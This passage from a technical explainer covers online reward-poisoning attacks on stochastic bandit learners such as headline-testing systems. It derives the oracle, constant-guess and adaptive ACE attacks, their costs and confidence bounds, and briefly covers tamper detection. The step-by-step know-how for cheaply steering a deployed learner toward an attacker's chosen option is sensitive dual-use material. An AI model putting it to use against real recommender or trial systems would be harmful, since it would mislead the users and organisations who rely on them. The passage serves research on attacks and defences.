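# Online attacks that learn the environment while poisoning a stochastic bandit learner

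## The bandit learner, the attacker and the cost of an attack

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward for it. The algorithm starts without information about which action gives the highest average reward and can only find out by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because the problem resembles a gambler's choice among machines that look alike but pay at different rates. In a *stochastic* bandit, each action's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average.

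A bandit algorithm learns only from the rewards it receives, so anyone who can alter those rewards can steer its choices. Theorists have studied such attacks since 2018. They mostly consider an attacker who works *online*, changing rewards one at a time while the algorithm runs, and who starts out knowing no more about the actions than the algorithm does. They ask how much the attacker must alter the rewards to make the algorithm settle on a bad action, and how the attacker can work out that amount during the attack.

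### Learning which headline to show

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets up the model with a standard example, a news site choosing headlines. When a visitor arrives, the site shows one of $K$ candidate headlines, and the visitor either clicks (a reward of 1) or doesn't (a reward of 0). Each headline is an *arm*, and the algorithm choosing among them is the *learner*. Arm $i$ has a mean reward $\mu_i$, here its click rate, which is unknown to the learner. The process runs for $T$ rounds, the *horizon*, and in each round the learner observes a reward only for the headline it showed.

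Real click data are very noisy. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) uses the archive of Upworthy, a US publisher that ran 32,487 tests of headlines and images between 2013 and 2015. On average, each version in a test was shown 3,569 times and got 54 clicks, a click rate of 1.52%. At that rate, the standard deviation of the reward from a single showing is about 0.12, eight times the mean. In one test, three headlines about New York's water supply got 15, 19 and 34 clicks from roughly 2,700 showings each. The third was probably the best, but the four-click difference between the first two could easily be luck.

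Theorists usually assume that rewards are *sub-Gaussian* with noise level $\sigma$, which means roughly that large deviations from the mean are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Upworthy gave every version in a test an equal share of the traffic and then used the winner. This yields clean comparisons but shows weak headlines to many visitors, and a news article goes stale within a day or two, as Ye and colleagues point out. A bandit learner shifts traffic as the evidence comes in. It has to *explore* by trying arms it is unsure about and *exploit* by choosing the arm that looks best so far. An unlucky start can leave it stuck with a mediocre headline if it explores too little, while exploring too much shows weak headlines to more visitors than necessary.

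*Regret* measures how well a learner handles this. It is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the truly best arm. If $N_i(T)$ is the *pull count* of arm $i$, the number of times the learner has chosen it by round $T$, and $\mu^*$ is the highest mean, then

$$R(T) = \sum_{i} (\mu^* - \mu_i)\, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average regret per round tends to zero. Good learners do much better, with regret growing only like $\log T$, which merely doubles when $T$ goes from a hundred thousand to ten billion. They can do this because, after $n$ pulls of an arm, its average observed reward is within about $\sqrt{\log T / n}$ of its true mean, up to a constant factor and with high probability. If an arm is worse than the best by $d$, the learner can therefore detect this once $n$ reaches the order of $\log T / d^2$,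 and a good learner rarely pulls the arm after that.

Learners of this kind are in commercial use. Ye and colleagues name Yahoo News and *The New York Times* among the publishers that have run them. In *How Headline Testing works*, Radke (2025) describes a headline tool from the analytics firm Parse.ly that uses Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms below. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports a full deployment of the same algorithm to choose video thumbnails, and *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) applies a variant of it to headlines written by a language model.

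### Three learning rules

Most work on attacks concerns three learners. All three start by pulling each arm once and keep a running average $\hat\mu_i$ of the rewards received from each arm $i$, but they differ in how they explore.

**Epsilon-greedy** picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. If $\varepsilon_t$ stays constant, the learner keeps trying bad arms forever and its regret is linear in $T$. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret becomes logarithmic if $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks like $1/t$. Their proof needs a known lower bound on the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the runner-up, and in their experiments a badly tuned rate made performance much worse.

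**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, tosses no coins. It scores each arm by its average plus a bonus for uncertainty and picks the highest score:

$$\text{score}_i = \hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{(\log t)/N_i}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ and $N_i$ are the arm's average and pull count just before round $t$. The bonus falls when the learner pulls the arm and rises slowly when it doesn't. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the bonus at round 1,000 is about 0.39 for an arm with 4 pulls and about 0.08 for an arm with 100. So the learner still returns to a neglected arm occasionally, at longer and longer intervals. For a close relative of this rule, Auer and colleagues showed that an arm worse than the best by $d$ receives at most about $8 \ln T / d^2$ pulls. Lai and Robbins had already proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best a learner can achieve.

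**Thompson sampling** explores through random draws. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) analyses a version in which the learner draws a number for each arm from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_i$ and variance $1/N_i$, then picks the arm with the largest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution and sometimes gets the largest draw by chance, while an arm with many pulls and a low average almost never does. When the rewards are clicks, practitioners usually replace the normal distribution with a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* starts from that form.

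All three rules depend on the rewards through the averages $\hat\mu_i$, and the learner has no second source against which to check them.

### The attacker between the learner and its rewards

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, set out the online attack that most later work takes as its starting point. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm $I_t$.
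2. The environment draws a *pre-attack reward* $r_t^0$ with mean $\mu_{I_t}$.
3. The attacker sees both the arm and the reward, chooses a number $\alpha_t$, and subtracts it.
4. The learner receives the *post-attack reward* $r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t$ and updates its average for that arm.

A positive $\alpha_t$ makes the arm look worse, a negative one makes it look better, and $\alpha_t = 0$ means no attack in that round. The attacker may use everything from earlier rounds to choose $\alpha_t$. The learner is unaware of the attacker. In Jun and colleagues' version, the attacker knows $\sigma$ but, like the learner, knows none of the means.

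This attacker is a *strong adversary*, which means it sees the chosen arm before deciding how to change the reward. A *weak adversary* must commit before the learner chooses an arm, and learners can defend against it much better.

Jun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hold this position because large systems split the work: one component selects the arm, another collects the reward, and a third updates the policy. Someone with access to the point where the system joins rewards to arms, or to the channel that carries the pairs onward, would see exactly the information that the model assumes an attacker has. They describe this as a possibility and don't report an actual incident. Their examples of harm include a news site that keeps showing certain articles to readers of one political camp, and a clinical trial that steers most patients toward one treatment.

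An *offline* attacker instead edits a stored batch of records before the learner trains on it. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives the example of a site that collects clicks by day and updates by night. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies an attacker who adds fake rewards to the log before deployment and cannot change anything afterwards. The offline attacker can examine the whole batch before making changes, whereas the online attacker must choose each $\alpha_t$ immediately, and each choice affects which arms the learner tries next.

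The attacker wants the learner to choose one particular arm, the *target arm*, which by convention is arm $K$. It is suboptimal, meaning that at least one other arm has a higher mean; otherwise an ordinary learner would find it unaided. What counts for the attacker is how far each *non-target arm* beats the target, so the *gap* of arm $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \max(0,\ \mu_i - \mu_K).$$

Gaps here are relative to the target, whereas textbooks on bandits usually measure them from the best arm. The *attack cost* is the total amount of alteration, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\alpha_t|$. On the headline site, erasing one click adds 1 to the attack cost. The sum is a fairly crude proxy for effort and the risk of detection, since one enormous change counts the same as many small ones that add up to it.

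An attack is *successful* if the learner chooses the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, written $N_K(T) = T - o(T)$, at a cost that grows more slowly than $T$. The definition limits the cost because an attacker willing to alter every reward could trivially get any arm chosen. When the cost grows more slowly than $T$, the average alteration per round shrinks toward zero, but the learner still loses close to $d \cdot T$ in total if the target is worse than the best arm by $d$.

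The model doesn't require the altered reward to be a possible value, as a real site would. A click, for example, is 0 or 1, so subtracting 0.3 from it produces a value that no visitor could have generated. Jun and colleagues put no limit on the size of $\alpha_t$, and they note that bounded or discrete rewards call for a separate analysis.

Later sections will return to the following example. There are two arms with normally distributed rewards. Arm 1 has mean 1 and arm 2, the target, has mean 0, so $\Delta_1 = 1$. The noise level is $\sigma = 0.1$. When the attacker has to estimate the means, it tolerates a probability of error of $\delta = 0.05$. Jun and colleagues and Liu and Shroff both run simulations on problems of this form. The problem is easy for the learner because the gap between the means is ten times the noise, so one pull of each arm is practically enough to show which is better.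 For the New York water headlines, the difference between the best and worst was less than a tenth of the noise. Over 100,000 rounds, a good learner collects a total reward close to 100,000 if it is not attacked and close to zero if an attack succeeds.

### The oracle attack

Suppose for a moment that the attacker knows every mean. Then the attack is easy, and Jun and colleagues use it as the benchmark for everything else. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, the attacker subtracts the gap plus a small margin $\xi > 0$. More exactly, it subtracts

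$$\alpha_t = \max(0,\ \mu_i - \mu_K + \xi),$$

which leaves alone any arm that already trails the target by $\xi$ or more. Whenever the learner pulls the target, the attacker does nothing.

This works because the learner still faces an ordinary stochastic bandit problem. Subtracting a constant from every reward of an arm shifts the arm's mean and leaves the noise unchanged. In the resulting problem, the target arm $K$ is the best and every other arm is worse by at least $\xi$. The learner's regret guarantee covers all stochastic bandit problems of this kind, so a learner with logarithmic regret pulls each arm $i \neq K$ at most $C_i \log T$ times in expectation, for some constant $C_i$ that does not depend on $T$. The target arm gets all the remaining rounds, $T$ minus a multiple of $\log T$.

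The cost follows directly. The attacker pays only when the learner pulls a non-target arm, and pays a fixed amount each time, so the expected total is at most

$$\sum_{i \neq K} C_i \cdot \max(0,\ \mu_i - \mu_K + \xi) \cdot \log T.$$

By Proposition 1 of Jun and colleagues, the oracle attack succeeds against any learner with logarithmic regret, at a cost logarithmic in $T$. Similar reasoning applies to every no-regret learner. In the altered problem, each non-target pull adds at least $\xi$ to the regret, so if that regret is at most $R$, there are at most $R/\xi$ such pulls, and the attack costs at most $(\max_i \Delta_i + \xi)\,R/\xi$. This bound is lower for learners with less regret. The argument does not cover a learner with a constant exploration rate. Such a learner never stops trying the non-target arms, so the attacker cannot confine them to a vanishing share of the rounds and the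 cost keeps growing, but the learner has linear regret even without an attack.

A small margin can raise the total cost, because the constants $C_i$ depend on $\xi$. The closer the altered arms are to the target, the longer the learner takes to tell them apart, and each of those pulls adds to the attacker's cost. For UCB in the running example, the selection rule gives an estimate. The learner pulls arm 1 again only while that arm's bonus exceeds the margin, roughly while $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T / N_1} > \xi$. Over 100,000 rounds, a margin of 0.1 lets the learner pull arm 1 about 100 times, at a total cost near 110. A margin of 0.2 allows about 25 pulls at a cost near 30, and a margin of 0.5 allows only four or five pulls at a cost of about 7. Up to a point, subtracting more each time makes the total cost much lower. For a known horizon, Jun and colleagues show that the best margin against a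 learner like UCB grows with $T$, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log T}$.

Any of these costs is tiny next to the learner's loss of almost 100,000.

The attacker could instead raise the target's rewards and leave the other arms alone, but the cost would then be linear in $T$. The attacker would add $\max_i \Delta_i + \xi$ to the reward each time the learner pulled arm $K$. In the altered problem the target would again be best by the same margin, so the learner would behave in the same way. A successful attack makes nearly every round a target pull, so this attacker would have to alter nearly every reward, whereas one who lowers the non-target arms alters rewards only in the few remaining rounds. In the running example, with a margin of 0.2, raising the target's rewards costs about 120,000, against about 30 for lowering arm 1's rewards. For this reason, the reward attacks that followed also leave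 the target's rewards untouched.

### Guessing a constant

Without the means the attacker cannot compute the gaps. The simplest substitute is to pick some number $A > 0$ and subtract it from every non-target reward, whichever arm it came from. Jun and colleagues call this the heuristic constant attack, and their Proposition 2 states when it works: against a learner with logarithmic regret, it succeeds if and only if

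$$A > \max_i \Delta_i,$$

and then the expected cost is of order $A \log T$.

The proof uses the same change of problem as before, in which the attack lowers the mean reward of every non-target arm by $A$. If $A$ exceeds the largest gap, all these arms fall below the target, and the learner's own guarantee ensures that it mostly pulls the target. If $A$ is smaller than the largest gap, at least one arm still beats the target, and the learner finds the best such arm and mostly pulls it. This is close to the worst outcome for the attacker, because almost every round adds $A$ to the attack cost, which therefore grows linearly, while the target still gets almost no pulls.

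Jun and colleagues ran both cases on the running example for 10,000 rounds, against epsilon-greedy and UCB. With $A = 1.2$, arm 1 appeared to have a mean of $-0.2$ against the target's 0, and the learner pulled the target in nearly all rounds. With $A = 0.8$, arm 1 appeared to have a mean of 0.2 and remained the better arm. At 0.8 per pull, the failed attack would have cost roughly 8,000 over the run. Long-run success changes abruptly when $A$ crosses the gap between the two arms' true means, which the attacker does not know.

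Liu and Shroff allow a separate guess $C_i$ for each arm. They state in Proposition 4 that the attack succeeds if and only if $C_i > \Delta_i$ for every non-target arm, at a cost of order $\sum_i C_i \log T$. (This condition is slightly too strict, since an arm already worse than the target needs no subtraction.) They also consider a guess exactly equal to the gap. The arm and the target then tie for best, so a regret guarantee does not determine how the learner divides its pulls between them, and the attacker may keep altering rewards in a fixed share of all rounds. A guess barely above the gap is little better in practice. In the running example, $A = 1.01$ satisfies the condition, but by the same rough calculation as before, UCB would still pull arm 1 several thousand times in 100,000 rounds.

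The attacker can remedy this by guessing high, at a cost that depends on the learner. Epsilon-greedy explores on a schedule that the attacker cannot influence. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$ and two arms, it pulls arm 1 about six times in 100,000 rounds, whatever the attacker subtracts, so the attack costs about 7 with $A = 1.2$ and about 60 with $A = 10$. UCB pulls arm 1 less often when $A$ is larger, and here the attack costs less with $A = 2$ than with $A = 1.2$. But once $A is large enough that UCB almost never pulls arm 1, raising it further does not reduce the pulls, and the cost rises in proportion to $A$. The waste is worse with more arms, because a single constant has to exceed the largest gap. If one headline beats the target by 1 and nine others beat it by 0.05, the attacker subtracts more than 1 from all ten.

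Guessing each gap separately would avoid that waste, but only if the attacker already had a fair idea of each one. The attacker therefore needs upper bounds on the gaps that are safe and not much too large, and no constant fixed in advance can guarantee both. In step 3 of the protocol, however, the attacker reads every reward before changing it, so it can estimate the gaps from those rewards during the attack.

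## How the attacker estimates the arms from intercepted rewards

An attacker who reads each reward before changing it can keep two averages for every arm. The *pre-attack mean* is the average of the rewards that the environment produced,

$$\hat\mu_i^0(t) = \frac{1}{N_i(t)} \sum_{s \le t,\ I_s = i} r_s^0,$$

and the post-attack mean $\hat\mu_i(t)$ is the average of the rewards that the learner received. The two differ by the average amount the attacker has subtracted from that arm. Since the attacker chose those amounts, it knows both averages, while the learner knows only the second.

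Suppose that arm 1 in the running example produces the rewards 1.08, 0.93, 1.02 and 0.97, and the attacker subtracts 1.2 from each. The attacker's average is 1.00, which is the true mean, while the learner's is $-0.20$. After a hundred such pulls, the learner's estimate would be very precise but still about 1.2 too low. The two averages agree only for the target arm, because the attacker leaves that arm's rewards unchanged.

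### The confidence radius

The attacker also has to know how far its averages might be from the true means. For a single arm and a number of rewards $n$ fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives

$$P\left(|\text{average of } n \text{ rewards} - \mu_i| \ge \eta\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability $p$ gives $\eta = \sqrt{(2\sigma^2/n)\log(2/p)}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p = 0.05$ and $n = 100$ rewards, $\eta$ is 0.027.

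The attacker cannot use this bound as it stands, because it checks its estimates repeatedly as rewards come in, and each check is another chance for error. The same problem arises in online experiments. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that companies often monitor these experiments continuously with methods meant for a fixed sample, which substantially raises the rate of false positives. With unlimited checks, an interval of the fixed-sample width is certain to miss the true mean at some point.

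There is a second complication. The learner decides when to pull an arm, and its decision depends on the arm's earlier rewards. Liu and Shroff call the attacker's averages unbiased, but this is only approximately right. Take an arm that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a learner that pulls it once and returns for a second pull only if the first paid 1. Half the time the average stays at 0, and otherwise it is 0.75 in expectation, so overall it is 0.375 instead of 0.5. In simulations, *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) found the same pattern in realistic learners: an arm with an unluckily low average gets fewer pulls afterwards, so the bad luck persists. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that at any fixed time the bias equals

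$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_i, N_i)}{\mathbb{E}[N_i]},$$

which is negative when higher rewards lead to more pulls, as they do for epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. For the attacker this is the wrong direction, since an underestimate of a non-target arm makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Both problems go away if the bound holds for every $n$ at once. Shin and colleagues imagine a table with one column per arm, filled in with random rewards before the first round. Each time the learner pulls an arm, it uncovers the next entry in that arm's column. Its choices determine how many entries it uncovers in each column but don't change the entries. At any moment, the attacker's average for an arm is therefore the average of the first $n$ entries in its column, for some $n$. If those averages are accurate for all $n$ in all columns, they are accurate whatever the learner does and whatever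 the attacker subtracts.

Jun and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by dividing up a total error probability $\delta$. They allow

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2 K}$$

for the average of the first $n$ rewards of each arm. The sum of $1/n^2$ over all positive integers is $\pi^2/6$, so these allowances add up to $\delta/K$ for one arm and to $\delta$ for all $K$ arms. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the *union bound*), so the chance of any failure anywhere is at most $\delta$. Putting $p = \delta_n$ into Hoeffding's bound gives the *confidence radius*

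$$\beta(n) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\left(\frac{K\,(\pi n)^2}{3\delta}\right)}.$$

Their Lemma 1 states the result: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\mu_i^0(t) - \mu_i| < \beta(N_i(t)) \quad \text{for every arm } i \text{ and every round } t$$

once the learner has pulled each arm at least once. Later attacks use the same radius, down to the constants, including the one in *Beyond Reward Suppression*.

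The horizon $T$ does not appear in $\beta$, so the attacker does not need to know how long the learner will run. Although $n$ also appears inside the logarithm, Jun and colleagues show that the radius shrinks with every reward as long as $\delta \le 1/2$. The radius depends only weakly on the number of arms. In the running example, raising the number of arms from two to 200 increases the radius after 100 pulls from 0.053 to 0.061, and dividing $\delta$ by 100 has the same effect.

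Guarding against every $n$ makes the radius wider, and the union bound widens it more than necessary. Howard and colleagues give a formula that depends on $n$ only through $\log\log n$ inside the root. For the running example, with the error probability split evenly between the two arms, the three radii compare as follows.

| Rewards from the arm | One arm, fixed $n$ | $\beta(n)$ | Howard and colleagues |
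|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.0086 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The newer formula is about a quarter tighter with 1,000 rewards but slightly wider with one reward. A successful attacker sees only a few rewards from each non-target arm, so it would gain little by switching to the newer formula.

The learner can also compute $\beta$, but its intervals are centered on averages of the altered rewards. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses these intervals to test for tampering. The learner checks whether the intervals it has computed for an arm at different times all share a common point. Without an attack, the probability that they don't is at most $\delta$. The test only checks whether the learner's data are consistent with each other, so it can't distinguish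 an arm whose rewards have all been reduced by the same amount from an arm that is actually worse. But an attacker who is still learning the gaps will want to change the amount as its estimates improve, and the test can detect such changes.

### From two estimates to a bound on the gap

As with a guessed constant, subtracting too little can make the whole attack fail, so the attacker wants an upper bound on each gap rather than a best guess. When the guarantee above holds, arm $i$'s true mean is below $\hat\mu_i^0(t) + \beta(N_i(t))$, and the target's is above $\hat\mu_K^0(t) - \beta(N_K(t))$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

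$$\Delta_i \le \max\left(0,\ \hat\mu_i^0(t) - \hat\mu_K^0(t) + \beta(N_i(t)) + \beta(N_K(t))\right).$$

The bound holds simultaneously for all arms and rounds with probability $1-\delta$, so using it repeatedly does not increase the attacker's risk of error. It can exceed the true gap by at most $2\beta(N_i(t)) + 2\beta(N_K(t))$, because each estimate can be off by one radius and the attacker adds another radius for each as a safety margin.

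In the running example, the true gap is 1. After one pull of each arm, the bound is typically around 1.62 and never above 2.25. Once the learner has pulled arm 1 four times and the target many thousands of times, the bound is typically about 1.20. Each arm has its own bound, so one strong competitor no longer means the attacker must make large changes to all the others. Liu and Shroff use this bound to build an attack that needs no knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

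### Little data on the non-target arms

The attacker can't choose which arms to sample, because the learner makes every choice. An attacker that can swap the learner's action, as in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), has some control over what it samples. The better the attack works, the less the attacker learns about the arms it is suppressing. In one of Jun and colleagues' simulations against UCB, the learner pulled the target in all but two of ten million rounds, and the attacker saw only two rewards from arm 1. At $\sigma = 0.1$, that leaves a radius of 0.25, almost as wide as at the start.

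Loose bounds do the attacker little harm. A loose bound on arm 1 makes the attacker alter a reward more than necessary only when the learner pulls arm 1, and each of those pulls also supplies a new reward that tightens the bound. Bounds therefore stay loose only for arms whose rewards the attacker rarely has to alter. Over the first four pulls in the running example, the radii for arm 1 add up to about 1, compared with 4 for the gap itself. If the learner went on to pull the arm a hundred times, the later alterations would be close to exact.

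The attacker's estimate of the target enters the bound for every other arm, and the attack itself improves that estimate. Without the attack, the learner in the same simulation pulled the target only 156 times, so an eavesdropper would have learned little about it. Under attack, nearly every round yields a new, unaltered reward from the target. After 1,000 of these rewards, the target contributes 0.019 to each gap bound, and after ten million, about 0.0003.

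### When the estimates go wrong

All of this rests on four conditions, and they fail in different ways.

The attacker has to know the noise level $\sigma$, and Jun and colleagues and most later work assume that it does. If the attacker's value is too low, every radius is too small and the gap bound may fall below the true gap, while a value that is too high leaves the bound valid but looser than necessary. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 1/2$ is always safe, as Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) note in *Bandits with heavy tail*, but it makes the bound very loose on real click data. For the three New York water headlines, with about 2,700 showings each, the radius is 0.062, while the click rates of the best and worst headlines differ by 0.007. The bound on that gap would be about 0.13, nearly twenty times too large. Howard and colleagues derive intervals for bounded rewards that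 adapt to the actual variance, which would suit this attacker much better.

When rewards have a known minimum, an attacker may be able to skip estimation. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 before and after the attack, and that neither the attacker nor the learner knows the means. Under these assumptions, an attacker could replace every non-target reward with 0, which would put those arms below any target with a positive mean. Estimating the means allows smaller changes. If a non-target arm has a mean reward of 0.9 and the target has a mean of 0.8, replacing the arm's rewards with 0 lowers them by 0.9 on average, whereas an attacker with good estimates needs to subtract only slightly more than 0.1 per pull.

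The noise also has to be light-tailed, meaning that extreme rewards are very rare. If the attacker knows only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee for a plain average widens in proportion to $\sqrt{1/p}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$. Because the attacker's allowance $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^2$, the resulting radius *grows* with $n$, roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, and is useless. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) describes the same failure for a learner that relies on plain averages. Bubeck and colleagues fix it with more robust estimators such as the median of means, which splits the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. An attacker could do this for the target arm, but it would have too few rewards from the non-target arms, because a 95% guarantee for a single estimate already requires 24 blocks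 of at least two rewards each. The non-target arms are also where one extreme reward among four can ruin the average.

The attacker's estimates also depend on the means staying fixed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which concerns tampering with the human comparisons used to train language models, notes that most earlier attacks on bandits assume reward distributions that don't change over time. When they do change, the attacker's average tracks the average of the past means, not the current one. Suppose arm 1's mean rises from 1 to 1.5 after four pulls. The gap bound of about 1.2 is now too low, and it takes roughly 15 more pulls of arm 1 to bring it back above the true gap. The target's estimate adjusts far more slowly because it averages many more pulls. If the target's mean falls by 0.5 after 50,000 pulls, another 1,000 pulls lower the average by only 0.01.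 The attacker's radius is then 0.003, but its actual error is 0.49. A learner that averages its whole history makes the same error about the target, but one that discards old rewards would detect the change before the attacker does.

Finally, the attacker has to see every reward and know which arm produced it. Missing some rewards at random would do limited damage, because the attacker could count only the rewards it saw and use the wider radius. Missing them selectively is much worse, because it biases the averages. If the attacker intercepts clicks more reliably than non-clicks, for example, its averages will be too high, and more data won't correct them. *Beyond Reward Suppression* explicitly rules this out by requiring that no reward be missing from the record because of its value.

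Whether anyone could have such access is disputed. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, consider it unrealistic because an attacker can register fake accounts but can't keep rewriting the ratings that thousands of real customers give to restaurants. That objection applies to outsiders but has less force against someone inside the system that delivers the rewards, which is the position Jun and colleagues had in mind. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, drop a different part of the assumption, that the attacker sees which arm the learner picks. Their attacker must know the means beforehand or estimate them in the early rounds, but in their model it sees the reward that every arm would have given in each round, so it gathers data on all the arms equally fast.

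## An attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm

The attacker can use the upper bound on the gap directly as the amount to subtract. Liu and Shroff call this attack *Adaptive attack by Constant Estimation*, or ACE. When the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$ in round $t$, the attacker subtracts

$$\alpha_t = \max\left(0,\ \hat\mu_i^0(t) - \hat\mu_K^0(t) + \beta(N_i(t)) + \beta(N_K(t))\right),$$

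and when the learner pulls the target, the attacker does nothing. To compute this, the attacker needs the noise level $\sigma$, the number of arms and a chosen error probability $\delta$. It doesn't need the learner's selection rule, the learner's parameters or the horizon.

### One round of the attack

Suppose that in the running example the learner has pulled the target 1,000 times and now pulls arm 1 for the tenth time. The environment produces a reward of 1.05. The attacker first adds this reward to its record for arm 1. Suppose the average for arm 1 is then 1.00 and the target's average is 0.00. The confidence radii are $\beta(10) = 0.138$ and $\beta(1{,}000) = 0.019$. The attacker therefore subtracts $1.00 - 0.00 + 0.138 + 0.019$, or about 1.16, from the reward, which is more than the true gap of 1. The learner receives $-0.11$.

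For a third arm with an average of $-0.5$ after ten pulls, the same sum would be about $-0.34$. The maximum in the formula would then be zero, and the attacker would leave the arm's reward unchanged because its average is already far enough below the target's.

The attacker includes the current reward in its average before computing $\alpha_t$. On the first pull of an arm, the average equals that reward, so the reward cancels out and the learner receives $\hat\mu_K^0(t) - \beta(1) - \beta(N_K(t))$ regardless of the arm's actual reward. By the tenth pull, the current reward makes up only a tenth of the average, and most of its noise reaches the learner. The formula also requires at least one reward from the target arm. If the learner tries arm 1 first, the attacker has to leave that reward unchanged or guess.

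### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 4 of Liu and Shroff covers any learner that, when nobody attacks, has logarithmic regret with probability at least $1-\delta$. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the theorem says, ACE makes such a learner pull the target $T - o(T)$ times, at a total cost of order

$$\sum_{i \neq K} \left(\Delta_i + 4\beta(1)\right) \log T.$$

The proof starts from the previous section's guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of the attacker's averages stay within their confidence radii in all rounds. When this holds, the attacker always subtracts more than the true gap, so every non-target arm looks worse than the target. A learner with logarithmic regret pulls an arm that looks worse only about $\log T$ times. The learner's own guarantee can also fail with probability $\delta$, which is why the theorem has $2\delta$. In the running example,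 the theorem's guarantee holds with probability at least 90%.

The last part bounds the cost. The attacker's upper bound exceeds the true gap by at most twice the sum of the two radii. The radius is largest after one reward, so no single alteration exceeds $\Delta_i + 4\beta(1)$. Multiplying this by the number of pulls gives the theorem's bound on the cost.

Liu and Shroff compare this with the oracle attack, whose bound has the small margin $\xi$ in place of $4\beta(1)$, and describe the difference as a bounded additive term. That term is multiplied by $\log T$, so not knowing the means raises the bound by a roughly constant factor that doesn't disappear over time. In the running example, $4\beta(1)$ is 1.25, a little more than the gap. On real click data it can be far larger. For the three New York water headlines, with the safe value $\sigma = 1/2$, it is about 6.5, while the best and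 worst click rates differ by 0.007.

The alterations are usually much smaller than the bound, because the proof treats every pull as if the attacker had only one reward from each arm. If the learner pulled arm 1 a hundred times in the running example, the attacker would typically subtract about 109 in total, while the bound allows 225. The attacker's ignorance therefore adds little to the amount subtracted per pull. The third part of the proof addresses the harder question of how many pulls the learner makes.

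### A margin that shrinks

The oracle attack puts every non-target arm below the target by a fixed margin of at least $\xi$. Under ACE, the margin in a given round is the amount by which $\alpha_t$ exceeds the gap. When the attacker's estimates hold, this margin is between zero and twice the sum of the two radii, and is typically near the sum. It was about 0.16 in the round worked out above. After 100 pulls of arm 1 it would be around 0.05, and it tends to zero as the pulls accumulate.

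This causes two difficulties for the third part of the proof. First, a learner needs about $\log T / d^2$ pulls to recognise an arm that trails by $d$, so a margin of 0.05 allows roughly 35 times as many pulls of arm 1 as the initial margin of 0.31 from a single radius. Second, each extra pull shrinks the margin further, which allows still more pulls. A logarithmic regret bound does not account for this feedback because it treats $d$ as a constant.

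The rewards the learner receives also drift. If the learner pulls the target first and then arm 1, its first reward from arm 1 will be about 0.62 below the target's average. By the hundredth pull, the reward will be only about 0.05 below on average. Arm 1 therefore seems to improve the more the learner pulls it. Regret guarantees for stochastic bandits assume that each arm's distribution never changes, so they don't cover an arm like this.

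To prove Theorem 4, Liu and Shroff show in the appendix that $\alpha_t$ exceeds the gap and then appeal to "the same argument in the proof of Proposition 4". That proposition concerns the constant attack, which shifts each arm's mean only once. Under ACE, the learner doesn't face a single shifted problem to which its guarantee could apply. By the same proposition, a guess exactly equal to the gap fails, and ACE's alterations approach that value if the learner keeps pulling the arm. So the proof as written doesn't establish the logarithmic number of pulls.

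The second difficulty, which Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, is that ACE makes the learner's rewards non-stationary, and a learner with low regret on stationary rewards may not have low regret when the rewards change. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) had the same problem in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*. Their attack changes its target rewards partway through, so they had to prove separately for each learner they studied that the learner tolerates the change.

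### What the shrinking margin costs against UCB

ACE works well against epsilon-greedy even though the margin shrinks. When epsilon-greedy exploits, it picks the arm with the highest average, and any positive margin keeps arm 1's average below the target's. In the running example, arm 1 gets only its six or so exploratory pulls, and the attack cost is about 8.

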